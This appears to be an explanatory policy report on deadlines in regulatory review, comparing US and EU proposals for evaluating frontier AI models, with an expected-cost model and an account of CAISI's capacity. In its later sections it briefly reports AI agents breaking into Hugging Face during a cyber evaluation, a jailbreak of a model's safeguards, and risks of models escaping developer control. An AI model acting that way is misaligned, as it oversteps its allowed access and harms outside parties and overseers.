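The council's penalty is losing the decision. A council that cares about a site will want to avoid that, but one facing an unpopular choice may be glad to let an inspector make it. The applicant has to wait again while the inspector works through other appeals, so an appeal makes sense mainly for someone who expects the council to refuse or never to decide. Appeals also require a second body with the expertise and time to do the first one's job. If every council fell behind at once, the backlog would move to the inspectors.

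### Asking a court for a date

In US federal law, the usual remedy is a lawsuit to make the agency act. Courts dismiss the case if Congress left the agency free not to act, according to the Congressional Research Service. The objectors in New England lost because of the same limit.

Someone who sues an agency over a missed deadline and wins usually gets another deadline. Open Casebook, a collection of law-school teaching materials, discusses a lawsuit over late FDA regulations and calls this remedy better than nothing but hardly sufficient when the agency has already missed one legal deadline. The FDA argued in that case that the rules were complex and that it would rather issue them in stages than issue bad ones quickly. To set a realistic date, a judge must decide how much of that to believe, though the agency knows far more about its work than the judge does.

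Judges are also cautious about enforcing deadlines against overloaded agencies. In *In re Barr Laboratories* (1991), Barr, a generic drug maker, complained that the FDA was missing its 180-day deadline for deciding on applications. The D.C. Circuit agreed that the agency was breaking the law but refused to order it to hurry, because moving Barr to the front of the queue would only delay other companies.

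It is hard to say how often such lawsuits succeed. A count of court orders would miss the cases in which an agency decides soon after the applicant sues, and prompting those decisions may be the remedy's main benefit. The reported cases aren't encouraging, though. In the 1984 case that set the standard test, the court issued no order even after a five-year wait, and Verizon did not get a permit through its Berkeley case despite the FCC's presumption in its favour.

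### The alternatives compared

| Remedy | Pressure on the reviewer | Does anything proceed unreviewed? | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User fees with performance targets | Strong while the agency depends on renewal of the fees; weaker for an application that is already late | No | Strong that approvals became faster; contested on safety |
| Refund of the fee | Weak where fees are small or the agency can obtain an extension | No | Weak: early official figures from Pennsylvania |
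| Cap on hourly fees | Potentially strong, and grows with every extra hour | No | None yet |
| Private reviewer | Moderate: the city loses control of the review | No, but the applicant may choose a lenient reviewer | Weak: the laws date from 2023 and 2025 |
| Appeal to a higher body | Moderate: the council loses the decision | No | Weak on speed, though the procedure is long established |
| Court order to decide | Weak to moderate: judges may excuse a heavy workload | No, unless the judge orders the permit itself | Moderate: individual cases show that relief is slow and uncertain |

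## What do proposals for frontier AI review do when time runs out?

No U.S. federal law requires the government to evaluate frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models, before developers release them. AI companies and members of Congress have proposed several ways to change that. The proposals differ on who would review a model and whether the reviewer could stop its release, so a missed deadline would have different effects under each one.

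### A waiting period without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) proposes that Congress first give CAISI permanent legal status, funding, quicker hiring and access to classified computers. Once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it for evaluation before public release. CAISI would test what a model can do, check how well its safeguards work and recommend improvements, but it couldn't approve or block the release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

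Under OpenAI's proposal, Congress would also set a deadline for the evaluation, though OpenAI doesn't suggest a length. If CAISI missed the deadline "due to bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer could "deploy without penalty".

This is a waiting period, not deemed approval. Suppose Congress chose 60 days, and a developer submitted a model on Monday 1 March 2027. If CAISI finished on 9 April and found nothing serious, the developer could release the model. If it found a serious danger, the developer could still release the model but would have to publish the finding and its own response. If CAISI hadn't finished by Friday 30 April, the developer could release the model the next day with no findings to publish.

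A missed deadline would therefore leave the public without a report before release. CAISI would have no power to refuse the release either way, so in this respect the proposal is weaker than a merger waiting period, during which the agencies can go to court to stop the deal.

Not having an approval could matter to a developer that sells to the government. OpenAI also proposes that federal agencies ban from government devices any frontier system that hasn't undergone "a recognized safety evaluation". The developer in the example could sell its model to the public on 1 May, but a federal office presumably couldn't use it until CAISI or another recognised evaluator had finished evaluating it.

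"Without penalty" seems to refer to the penalty for releasing a model before a mandatory evaluation is complete. The phrase probably wouldn't protect a developer whose model later caused severe harm, since the same document opposes blanket safe harbours from liability.

Congress would have to work out most of the clock's details. The proposal doesn't specify what starts the clock, whether it pauses while CAISI waits for access to the model, or whether CAISI must finish its evaluation after a release. The phrase "other constraints" could cover a delay that the developer caused. OpenAI calls its recommendations guiding principles and expects government, industry and technical experts to refine them. Some outside checks wouldn't depend on this clock. Developers could share a model with independent testers before or during CAISI's evaluation, and CAISI-certified organisations would periodically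 assess developers above a capability threshold.

### A 90-day review with no stated default

An earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced it that December. A developer would have run an evaluation designed by the office, covering chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, and submitted the results with a written notice. The office could then have opened a review, which it would have had to complete within 90 days. It could have prohibited the release if the developer hadn't done enough to reduce those risks, and would have had five days after finishing the review to tell the developer.

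The bill had no provision for a review that was still unfinished on day 91. It banned a developer from deploying a model only if the office had already prohibited that model, so a developer that had heard nothing by day 91 could apparently have gone ahead. Read literally, the bill set a 90-day deadline for the office but did not require the developer to wait for the review. By the same reasoning, a developer that had completed the evaluation and sent the notice could have deployed on day 2. The Commerce Department might have closed this gap by regulation, because the bill let it set timelines for the developers' duties.

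A late prohibition might also have been valid. The office's power depended on completing a review and promptly reporting the result, and no clause ended that power after 90 days. If a developer had released its model on day 91, the office could perhaps have banned it on day 120, when customers were already using it.

The office also had some control over when the clock started, because the 90 days ran from the day it accepted a developer's notice rather than the day the notice arrived. Los Angeles had used the same kind of control to delay its permit deadlines.

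A developer could ask for a second review of a prohibited model, and the clock for that review did start on receipt. But if the second review ran late, the model stayed prohibited, because no clause lifted the ban. If the regulator missed a deadline, then, the developer's position would have stayed the same, whether it was free to deploy or prohibited from doing so.

In 1978, ACUS warned about unstated defaults of this kind. Congress never had to resolve the problem in this bill, which expired when that Congress ended, about two weeks after the bill was introduced.

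### Too little time as a violation

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in the same month as OpenAI's plan, has no review clock because no office would have to finish anything before a release. Developers would test their own models for risks from biological weapons, cyber operations, loss of control and automated research. They would publish the results when they released a significantly more capable model, and a report on their overall risks at least every six months. They would also have to engage an independent evaluator regularly to examine their models and publish a review of the latest risk report.

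The company thinks there should be some way to block or deter dangerous releases, but it offers options instead of recommending one. A government agency could act if:

- the developer hadn't published the required documents or completed the evaluation;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator hadn't had enough time or access to do the job properly;
- the developer or the evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

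The agency could seek a fine or a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the violation. In extreme cases it could seek limits on models already in use.

If an evaluator runs out of time, OpenAI's plan lets the developer release its model, but under one option in Anthropic's framework, the developer may have committed a violation that could delay its next release. The difference is partly due to who does the evaluation. In OpenAI's plan it is CAISI, and a developer can't hire more staff for CAISI. In Anthropic's option the developer engages the evaluator, and can give it more time by starting earlier or releasing later.

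Anthropic's proposed safeguards against overreach include a time limit. One option is to require the agency to ask a court for every remedy. If a catastrophe seemed imminent, the agency could first impose provisional remedies, which would be "reversed after a set period if a court does not uphold them". A restriction could then end because a judge was slow, even if the agency had done its work on time. Anthropic doesn't say how long the period should be, and suggests fast-tracking the lawsuits as an alternative.

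CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported that by October the company had turned these ideas into a draft bill and was showing it to members of Congress. The draft would require evaluators to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours if they found an imminent risk. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the department could then act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. To qualify, the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control, and be one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage.

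On that description, delay would favour the developer at both stages, because the model would stay available if the department never went to court and, if it did, until the judge ruled. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA.

The draft would also bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. Anthropic recently experienced such a suspension. Export-control restrictions stopped access to two of its models on 12 June, and the government lifted the restrictions 18 days later, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*.

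### How silence ends a prohibition under the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let a developer release a frontier model without waiting for a review, but the developer would have to publish a report on the model before or at release. The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years, would also need an assessor licensed by the Commerce Department.

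The assessor would examine how well the developer manages catastrophic risks, including risks from models it uses only internally, and report at least every six months. If a report was late, the developer's models would stay available, though the assessor could lose its licence. The duty to retain an assessor would begin no earlier than a year after the Commerce Department first licensed one that could take on a client. The department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, but if it took three years, the largest developers would go without these assessments for at least four years.

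An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The bill uses the same casualty and damage thresholds as Anthropic's draft. The Secretary could issue an emergency order suspending or restricting the model but would have no deadline to do so, and the developer could continue if the Secretary did nothing.

Silence after the Secretary had issued an order would have the same effect, because the order would lapse. The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination, which would last at most 45 days. The developer could request a hearing within 10 days of receiving the order, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. In the example below, the developer makes the request on the last day allowed.

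| Date in 2027 | Event | Days since the order |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 March | The developer receives the provisional order | 0 |
| Thursday 11 March | The developer asks for a hearing | 10 |
| Saturday 10 April | The Secretary's decision is due | 40 |
| Thursday 15 April | The provisional order lapses | 45 |

To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary would have to replace the provisional order with a final one before 15 April. The bill allows a final order only while a provisional order is in effect and, if the developer has asked for a hearing, only after the Secretary has decided the matter. If the Secretary had not decided the matter before 15 April, the provisional order would lapse and the Secretary could no longer issue a final one. The Secretary also could not issue a new provisional order unless the facts had materially changed.

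A five-day delay could therefore free a model from the provisional order even if the Secretary considered it an imminent danger to many lives. The Secretary would have a slightly bigger margin if the developer asked for a hearing sooner. After a decision, the provisional order would last up to seven more days, still subject to the 45-day limit. If the developer didn't ask for a hearing, the Secretary could issue a final order after the first 10 days and before day 45.

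No other official could easily make up for the mistake, because under the bill these orders are the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

A final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it. Each renewal would last up to 90 days and would need a new finding based on the facts at the time. A final order issued on 14 April, for example, would expire on 13 July. An official who forgot to renew it couldn't issue another on the same facts, because a new final order would again need a provisional order first.

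The limits are this short because a provisional order can rest on very little evidence. The Secretary could issue one before completing a technical assessment and, in an emergency, before hearing from the developer. Courts couldn't review it until a final order followed, except on constitutional claims. Without an automatic lapse, a developer might face an indefinite ban that nobody had properly justified.

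Silence would have the opposite effect on a developer's request to lift an order. Suppose the developer fixed the problem in May and asked the Secretary to rescind the final order. The Secretary would have 14 days to answer, but the bill sets no consequence for missing that deadline, and an order stays in force until it lapses or the Secretary or a court ends it. The developer might have to wait until July even if the model was already safe. If it released the model anyway, it could face a penalty of up to $10 million a day.

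These deadlines would be less vulnerable to overload than OpenAI's waiting period. CAISI would have to evaluate every covered model in time, whereas the Secretary would have to meet deadlines only for models that someone had already identified as dangerous. The developer couldn't create much extra work with repeated requests, because the Secretary could summarily deny any that relied on no substantial new facts. But if nobody noticed the danger, there would be no order. The lapse rules can't make up for a weak assessment, whereas a finished evaluation under OpenAI's plan might have revealed the problem before release.

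### Where the bills stand

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. It had five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

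By the start of December, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might advance it without Obernolte. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would override only weaker state laws, expand incident reporting, and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models. None of the reported changes concerns the emergency orders.

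Democrats won control of both chambers in November, and Frank Pallone is in line to chair the committee from January, according to *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026). If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Congress also has competing proposals. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted their own bill on catastrophic risks, The News International reported in October. In November three House members published an outline of another bill, which Rep. Sara Jacobs' office announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Anthropic's text was still an early, private draft, according to Baker Botts.

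### The White House's voluntary framework

The Trump administration has relied on voluntary cooperation. President Trump's executive order on advanced AI innovation and security asks companies to share previews of powerful new models with the government before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The order also required officials to prepare a framework for evaluating the models.

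The White House's framework for testing AI models was finished by its 1 August deadline. But Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House wouldn't disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

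Outsiders therefore can't tell how long a government evaluation is supposed to take, or what officials do if it runs late. But because the framework is voluntary, officials' silence can't by itself keep a model off the market. If a company shares a preview and hears nothing, it can still release the model, and the government loses its chance to raise concerns first. A company can also release a model without sharing a preview at all.

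On 29 September Trump and executives from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a one-page accord. Each company promised internal controls, an internal team to test them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. As Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains, the accord isn't legally binding, imposes no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance.

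The companies met administration officials on 3 December to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have their board committees meet by 31 January. These deadlines apply to the companies themselves. The accord doesn't make a release wait for an auditor, so a late audit wouldn't delay the release.

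### Deemed approval for AI tests in Europe

Article 60 of the EU AI Act already contains a form of deemed approval. The article lets companies test certain high-risk AI systems in real-world conditions before putting them on the market. The version adopted in 2024 covers the uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring and exam marking. In 2025 the European Commission proposed extending it to AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys.

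The company has to send a test plan to the market surveillance authority in the member state where the test will take place. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the test and the plan count as approved. In member states whose law doesn't provide for tacit approval, the company has to keep waiting for permission.

The Act limits the harm that an unexamined test could do. A test may last up to six months, and the company can extend it by up to six more if it notifies the authority and explains why it needs the time. Participants generally have to give informed consent and can withdraw at any time, with an exception for some law-enforcement tests. The company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. If there is a serious incident, the company must report it and either reduce the danger immediately or suspend the test.

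After the 30 days, the authority can still demand information, carry out unannounced inspections, require changes, or suspend or end the test. These powers make the default resemble the FDA's 30-day rule for drug trials. They work best if somebody notices the problem and the company can undo the damage. For example, a firm can reconsider a job applicant rejected by a faulty system, but only if someone discovers the fault before the firm fills the job.

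Article 60 could apply if a company built a recruitment system on a frontier model and wanted to test it on real applicants, but it doesn't govern the general release of the model itself. Approval by default would permit only the test, and the company would have to meet the Act's other requirements before selling the system.

### The texts compared

| Text and status | Who reviews | Time allowed | Can the reviewer stop the activity? | If time runs out |
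|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's plan (company proposal, June 2026) | CAISI | A statutory period of unspecified length | No | The developer may release the model |
| Anthropic's framework (company proposal, June 2026) | An independent evaluator, with possible agency oversight | No clock before release | The evaluator can't; an agency or court could under some options | A provisional remedy ends if a court hasn't upheld it |
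| Anthropic's draft bill (private draft, October 2026) | An evaluator registered with the Commerce Department | No release deadline reported; 72 hours to report an imminent risk | No; only a judge can, at the department's request | The model stays available |
| FRONTIER Act, assessments (House bill, July 2026) | A licensed assessor | A report at least every six months | No, but it must refer imminent risks to the Secretary | The model stays available |
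| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | The Secretary of Commerce | Up to 45 days for a provisional order; 90 for a final one, renewable | Yes | The prohibition ends |
| FRONTIER Act, requests to lift an order | The Secretary of Commerce | 14 days | An order is already in force | The prohibition continues until it lapses or the Secretary or a court ends it |
| S. 5616 (Senate bill, 2024, expired) | A new office in the Commerce Department | 90 days from acceptance of the notice | Yes | Not stated; the developer could apparently release the model |
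| White House framework (finished August 2026, unpublished in September) | The federal government | Not disclosed | Not under the voluntary framework | The company may release the model |
| EU AI Act, Article 60 (enacted) | The national market surveillance authority | 30 days | Yes, including after the test has begun | Deemed approval of the test, unless national law doesn't provide for tacit approval |

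## Would default approval suit frontier AI review?

If CAISI missed its deadline under OpenAI's plan, the public would face much the same risk as under deemed approval, because people could use a model that no government evaluator had finished examining. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on the drawbacks of delay, the harm the model could do and the developer's ability to withdraw it.

### The case for releasing on time

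When a review runs late, the developer loses more than the public does, because its rivals keep working. If a new model stayed ahead of its competitors for seven weeks, a 30-day overrun would use up more than half of that lead. Users must use an older or weaker model in the meantime, but they can often buy one from another company that is nearly as good.

Delay can also hurt the people who defend computer systems. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, describes Anthropic's Claude Mythos as part of a marked jump in AI models' ability to carry out large cyberattacks on their own. Weeks after Mythos was released, the federal agency that protects critical infrastructure still had no access to it. A US review also cannot hold back foreign models. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 as an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run.

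Critics of pre-approval also worry about giving officials the power to keep a model off the market just by staying silent, which is hard to challenge. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that any office with this power would probably punish politically disfavoured companies.

Londoño's main example is the June shutdown of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The government barred foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic found the order so complex to enforce that it cut off all users. Londoño objects that officials relied on verbal evidence, produced no report of an expert evaluation and left Anthropic to negotiate in private. OpenAI also delayed GPT-5.6 after a reported White House request, and Londoño calls the result "a licensing system in disguise".

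The fear of favouritism has some basis. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as head of CAISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* links his removal partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic. If developers could release models once the deadline passed, officials who wanted to stop a release would have to issue an order, which a court could review.

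But a deadline for CAISI wouldn't have prevented the June shutdown. The government used export controls, and Transformer found that CAISI was only peripherally involved. Congress would also have to limit those other powers, as the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would. Londoño wants Congress to set clear criteria and check officials' power, but he doesn't ask for release at a deadline. He thinks even a process like the FDA's would be more predictable than the present one. His argument supports giving developers a decision they can contest, which they could also get through a right to appeal the regulator's silence.

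OpenAI's version is easier to defend because CAISI couldn't block a model even if it finished on time. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, finds it hard to argue against an evaluation that has a time limit and doesn't by itself stop a release. If the results were alarming enough, he expects the government would act with or without specific authority and the major developers would cooperate. But if CAISI ran out of time before it had results on a dangerous model, the government might not know it had reason to act.

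### The objection from overload

Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, examined OpenAI's plan clause by clause in June 2026. She objects that the rule would constrain developers least when CAISI had the least capacity. Precaution would normally mean waiting until someone has checked for danger, but under this rule a model could be released because the regulator was too busy to check it. Khan accepts that disclosure and later liability could work for most risks, but neither can undo a catastrophe. She recommends either funding CAISI to match its workload or replacing automatic release with a time-limited extension.

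OpenAI's plan partly addresses her point, because the duty to submit models would begin only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. If Congress never funded the office properly, review would never become mandatory and there would be no deadline to miss. But capacity can shrink after the duty begins, and a harder model can take longer to test. Congress would therefore need to have someone check each year whether CAISI could still do the work, and to specify what happens if it can't.

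A supporter of release could reply that extensions become routine. An office that always takes an extra 30 days just has a longer deadline, and officials could use the extra time to pressure a company they dislike. Allowing only one extension, of fixed length, limits both problems but doesn't remove them.

The choice of default also affects whether developers want CAISI to have a larger budget. Every developer would want more reviewers if a late review kept its models off the market. But if models were approved when CAISI missed its deadline, a developer that feared embarrassing findings would benefit from fewer reviewers. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the office more money, but a statute would also apply to companies that don't want that.

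### An expected-cost test

Suppose CAISI has reached its deadline and needs $w$ more days. Let $p$ be the chance that the model has a serious defect, $H$ the harm the defect would cause, and $r$ the share of that harm that the developer could avoid by withdrawing the model later. Let $d$ be the cost of each day's delay if the model is sound. Release at the deadline is better only if

$$pH(1-r) < (1-p)dw.$$

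The left side is the expected harm from releasing now, and the right side is the expected loss from delaying a sound model. The main addition to the earlier calculation for the storage depot is the chance to withdraw the product.

The figures below are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities. They assume a 2 per cent chance of a serious defect, harm of $100 billion, a delay cost of $10 million a day and 30 extra days. For an open-weight model, $r$ is zero because the developer can't recall copies that other people have downloaded. For a *hosted* model, which runs on computers the developer controls, $r$ is set at 0.9 because the developer can switch it off.

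| Model | Expected harm from release | Expected cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | $2 billion | $294 million | Wait |
| Hosted | $200 million | $294 million | Release |

The result for the hosted model depends heavily on how much harm withdrawing it would prevent. If withdrawal avoided only 80 per cent of the harm, the expected harm would be $400 million and waiting would be cheaper. Anthropic's June shutdown shows that a company can withdraw hosted models, but withdrawal does little good if a user has already obtained instructions for a weapon or stolen a hospital's data.

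### Why lateness is evidence

The calculation for the hosted model uses the 2 per cent chance of a defect from before the review began. By the deadline, the regulator also knows that the reviewers haven't finished, perhaps because they found something strange and are running more tests.

Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 models are defective, and that reviews overrun the deadline for 60 per cent of defective models and 20 per cent of sound ones. Reviews would then overrun for 12 defective models and 196 of the 980 sound ones. A late review would therefore involve a defective model in 12 out of 208 cases, or about 5.8 per cent.

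With that figure, the expected harm from releasing the hosted model rises to about $577 million, while the expected cost of waiting falls slightly to $283 million, so waiting is now cheaper. This holds whenever the chance of a defect exceeds about 2.9 per cent. A late review would imply a chance above that level even if defective models were only one and a half times as likely as sound ones to overrun the deadline.

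This also assumes reviewers would find every defect in the extra 30 days. If they found only half, waiting would avoid about $288 million of expected harm, and the two choices would be almost equal.

The cause of the delay matters even more. If CAISI is late because half its staff have left, reviews of sound and defective models are equally likely to overrun. The chance of a defect stays at 2 per cent, and releasing the hosted model is still better than delaying it. OpenAI's clause mostly lists causes unrelated to the model under review, but its "other constraints" could also cover a reviewer's need for another week to follow up a worrying result. A better clause would treat delays caused by such results separately.

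CAISI would have to say whether a delay came from a backlog or from suspicion about the model, and an overloaded office could claim to be suspicious of every model it hadn't started reviewing. That would be harder if CAISI had to describe the result it was investigating, at least confidentially to a judge or an inspector general.

### How much CAISI can review

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was recently renamed, and NIST's page under the new name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists neither a budget nor a staff figure.

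The centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it had in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. IFP puts the centre's funding at about $15 million, counting a $10 million loan from a government technology fund that was spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. In November ABC News put the annual figure at $10 million, about an eighth of the budget of the centre's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute.

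Transformer reports that the British institute has more than three times CAISI's staff. CAISI's budget sets a rough ceiling on its staff. IFP estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year in total. At that rate, $15 million would pay for 43 people and $10 million for 29, with nothing left for computing or contractors.

By 5 May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That is about 17 a year if they all took place after the start of 2024. Developers submit models voluntarily, so this pace doesn't measure the centre's full capacity. The total also doesn't show how thorough each evaluation was.

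The same announcement covered new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Including Anthropic and OpenAI, five developers now give CAISI early access, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. NIST's announcement doesn't give the number of models they release. If each developer submitted one model a quarter, CAISI would have 20 to review each year, slightly more than its past pace. If each submitted one every two months, CAISI would have 30 a year, and at its past pace it would miss the deadline on at least 43 per cent of them.

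More money would help CAISI, but perhaps not quickly. IFP estimates that CAISI needs $26 million a year for basic evaluations and $84 million for everything the administration has asked it to do. The White House requested $27 million for fiscal 2027. A House committee approved a bill in June that would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, told a hearing in July that CAISI really needed closer to $100 million. At the same hearing Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector, FedScoop reported.

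The office has also lost leaders. Burns's successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now runs the centre as acting director. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and the National Cyber Director. According to ABC News, some observers hope the move will bring the centre more influence and money, while critics fear political interference with its findings.

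Outsiders can no longer easily check CAISI's work. A June letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cited reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. If a deadline rule depended on why a review was late, the public would need at least a short published explanation of the delay.

### Could five developers overload it?

A developer could keep CAISI busy without inventing harmless products, because it already produces many real versions of its models. OpenAI proposes thresholds for deciding when a new version needs another evaluation. If the thresholds are low, five companies could submit dozens of versions a year without any bad intent. If they are high, a company could reach a dangerous capability through small updates that never trigger a review.

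Some repeat reviews would be quick. IFP expects that evaluators could use a set of tests for many years after building it. But they still have to find the combination of tools and instructions that brings out a model's full abilities, and read hundreds of pages of its output to understand why it passed or failed.

A developer could use up review time by giving CAISI late access, which would cost less than making extra filings. Developers often give CAISI a version of a model with reduced safeguards, so that evaluators can see what the underlying model can do. Suppose a developer submits the ordinary version on day 1 of a 60-day review but doesn't send the reduced-safeguard version until day 40. CAISI then has 20 days for the most important tests. Congress could prevent this by starting the clock only when CAISI has everything on a fixed list. The list would have to be set by statute or regulation.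 Otherwise, CAISI could delay the start, as Californian cities did.

A developer's incentive to delay a review past its deadline depends on what a finished review can do. Under OpenAI's plan, a developer that escaped review would only avoid publishing the findings, and it might lose federal customers. The incentive would be much stronger if CAISI or another body could block a model. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted such a power. If Congress combined a veto with automatic release, a missed deadline could be worth billions of dollars to a developer. There is no public evidence that any developer has tried to delay CAISI in this way, and developers have little reason to while testing is voluntary.

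### What a review before release misses

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools, during a cyber evaluation. The harm came from the developer's own testing, whereas a review before public release is meant to protect people from a model's future users. Such a break-in could have happened while CAISI's clock was running, or before the developer had submitted anything.

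Delaying a model's release doesn't remove this risk, because the developer can keep using the model internally. The test above should therefore count only the harm that waiting could prevent. If half of the $100 billion could come from internal use even without a release, the expected harm from releasing the late hosted model would fall from $577 million to $288 million, almost the same as the cost of waiting.

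The periodic assessments in OpenAI's plan would cover powerful internal deployments, security and monitoring. If they began early enough, they would be more likely than any rule about the release date to catch weak containment during testing.

A finished review can miss things too. Londoño writes that Anthropic claimed government officials had tested its models and given assurances that they were safe. Another company later reported a *jailbreak*, a way around Fable's safeguards, and the government imposed its restrictions. Whichever default applies at the deadline, reviewers need a way to reopen a case after release.

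### Five other designs

| Design | What happens if CAISI is late | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic extension | The developer waits for one more fixed period | A firm limit and a written account of the unfinished tests |
| Staged release | A small group gets access while the review continues | A hosted model and public rules for choosing the group |
| Outside evaluator | A certified evaluator finishes the review | Qualified people, full access and pay the developer can't influence |
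| Escalation | A named official decides within a few days | Legal authority, published reasons and a rule for the official's own silence |
| Default for minor updates | Small changes go ahead, while major models wait | A measurable definition of a minor update |

An automatic extension is the simplest change to OpenAI's plan. In the late hosted case it is worthwhile, because it costs $283 million and avoids $577 million of expected harm. But the same reasoning could justify another extension on day 30. If defective models were again three times as likely to overrun, the chance of a defect would rise from 5.8 to about 15.5 per cent. A second overrun caused by the same staff shortage would be much weaker evidence of a defect. Congress would have to set a limit, and a sensible one is a single extension unless CAISI can point to a specific result that worries it.

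Staged release does better on these numbers than either full release or a complete wait. If limiting access to a few thousand users cuts the possible harm by 95 per cent and halves the cost of delay, the expected harm is $29 million and the delay costs $141 million, a total of $170 million. The first users could include hospitals and power companies that want to find their own weaknesses before attackers do. An open-weight release can't work this way, because one recipient could publish the files. Choosing the first users also brings back the problem of favouritism, since early access to a leading model is valuable.

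An outside evaluator would keep the model under review without waiting for CAISI to hire. The main obstacle is a shortage of people who can do the work. Khan argues that no meaningful pool of qualified auditors exists yet, and that with roughly five frontier developers, the government might get models assessed sooner by doing it itself. Independence is another problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) points out that safety claims still rest on companies' own tests or on evaluators the companies choose, and proposes a body to accredit and fund independent ones. According to CNA, Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay evaluators if the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator hoping for another contract would still have a reason to be lenient, as an engineer hired by a builder does. CAISI could reduce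 that incentive by assigning evaluators from a list and paying them out of a common fund.

Escalation would make one person answerable for a late review. CAISI might send the unfinished file to the Secretary of Commerce, who would have ten days to permit the release, extend the review once or restrict the model. This would work well when the tests are nearly complete and someone has to make a judgment, but badly when CAISI is overloaded, because the Secretary would know even less about the model than CAISI did. It would also expose the decision to more political influence. Transformer describes the June shutdown as the outcome of a struggle for influence among people close to the president. Requiring the Secretary to publish reasons and allowing a quick appeal to a court would give a disfavoured company some protection. Congress would still have to decide what happens if the Secretary doesn't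 act within ten days.

Default approval fits minor updates much better than new models. If an update had a 0.1 per cent chance of introducing a serious defect, the expected harm would be $10 million for a hosted model and $100 million for an open-weight one. If a day's delay cost as much as it does for a new model, waiting 30 days would cost about $300 million in either case. Even a late review should rarely change that result. Default approval would also free CAISI's staff to work on the models that most need review.

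The definition of "minor" would have to depend on more than the version number. A small amount of extra training can weaken a model's safeguards, and a new tool can let an existing model act on other people's computers. CAISI should compare each update with the last version it fully reviewed. If it compared each update only with the previous one, a developer could make ten permitted changes in a row and release a very different model without a completed review.
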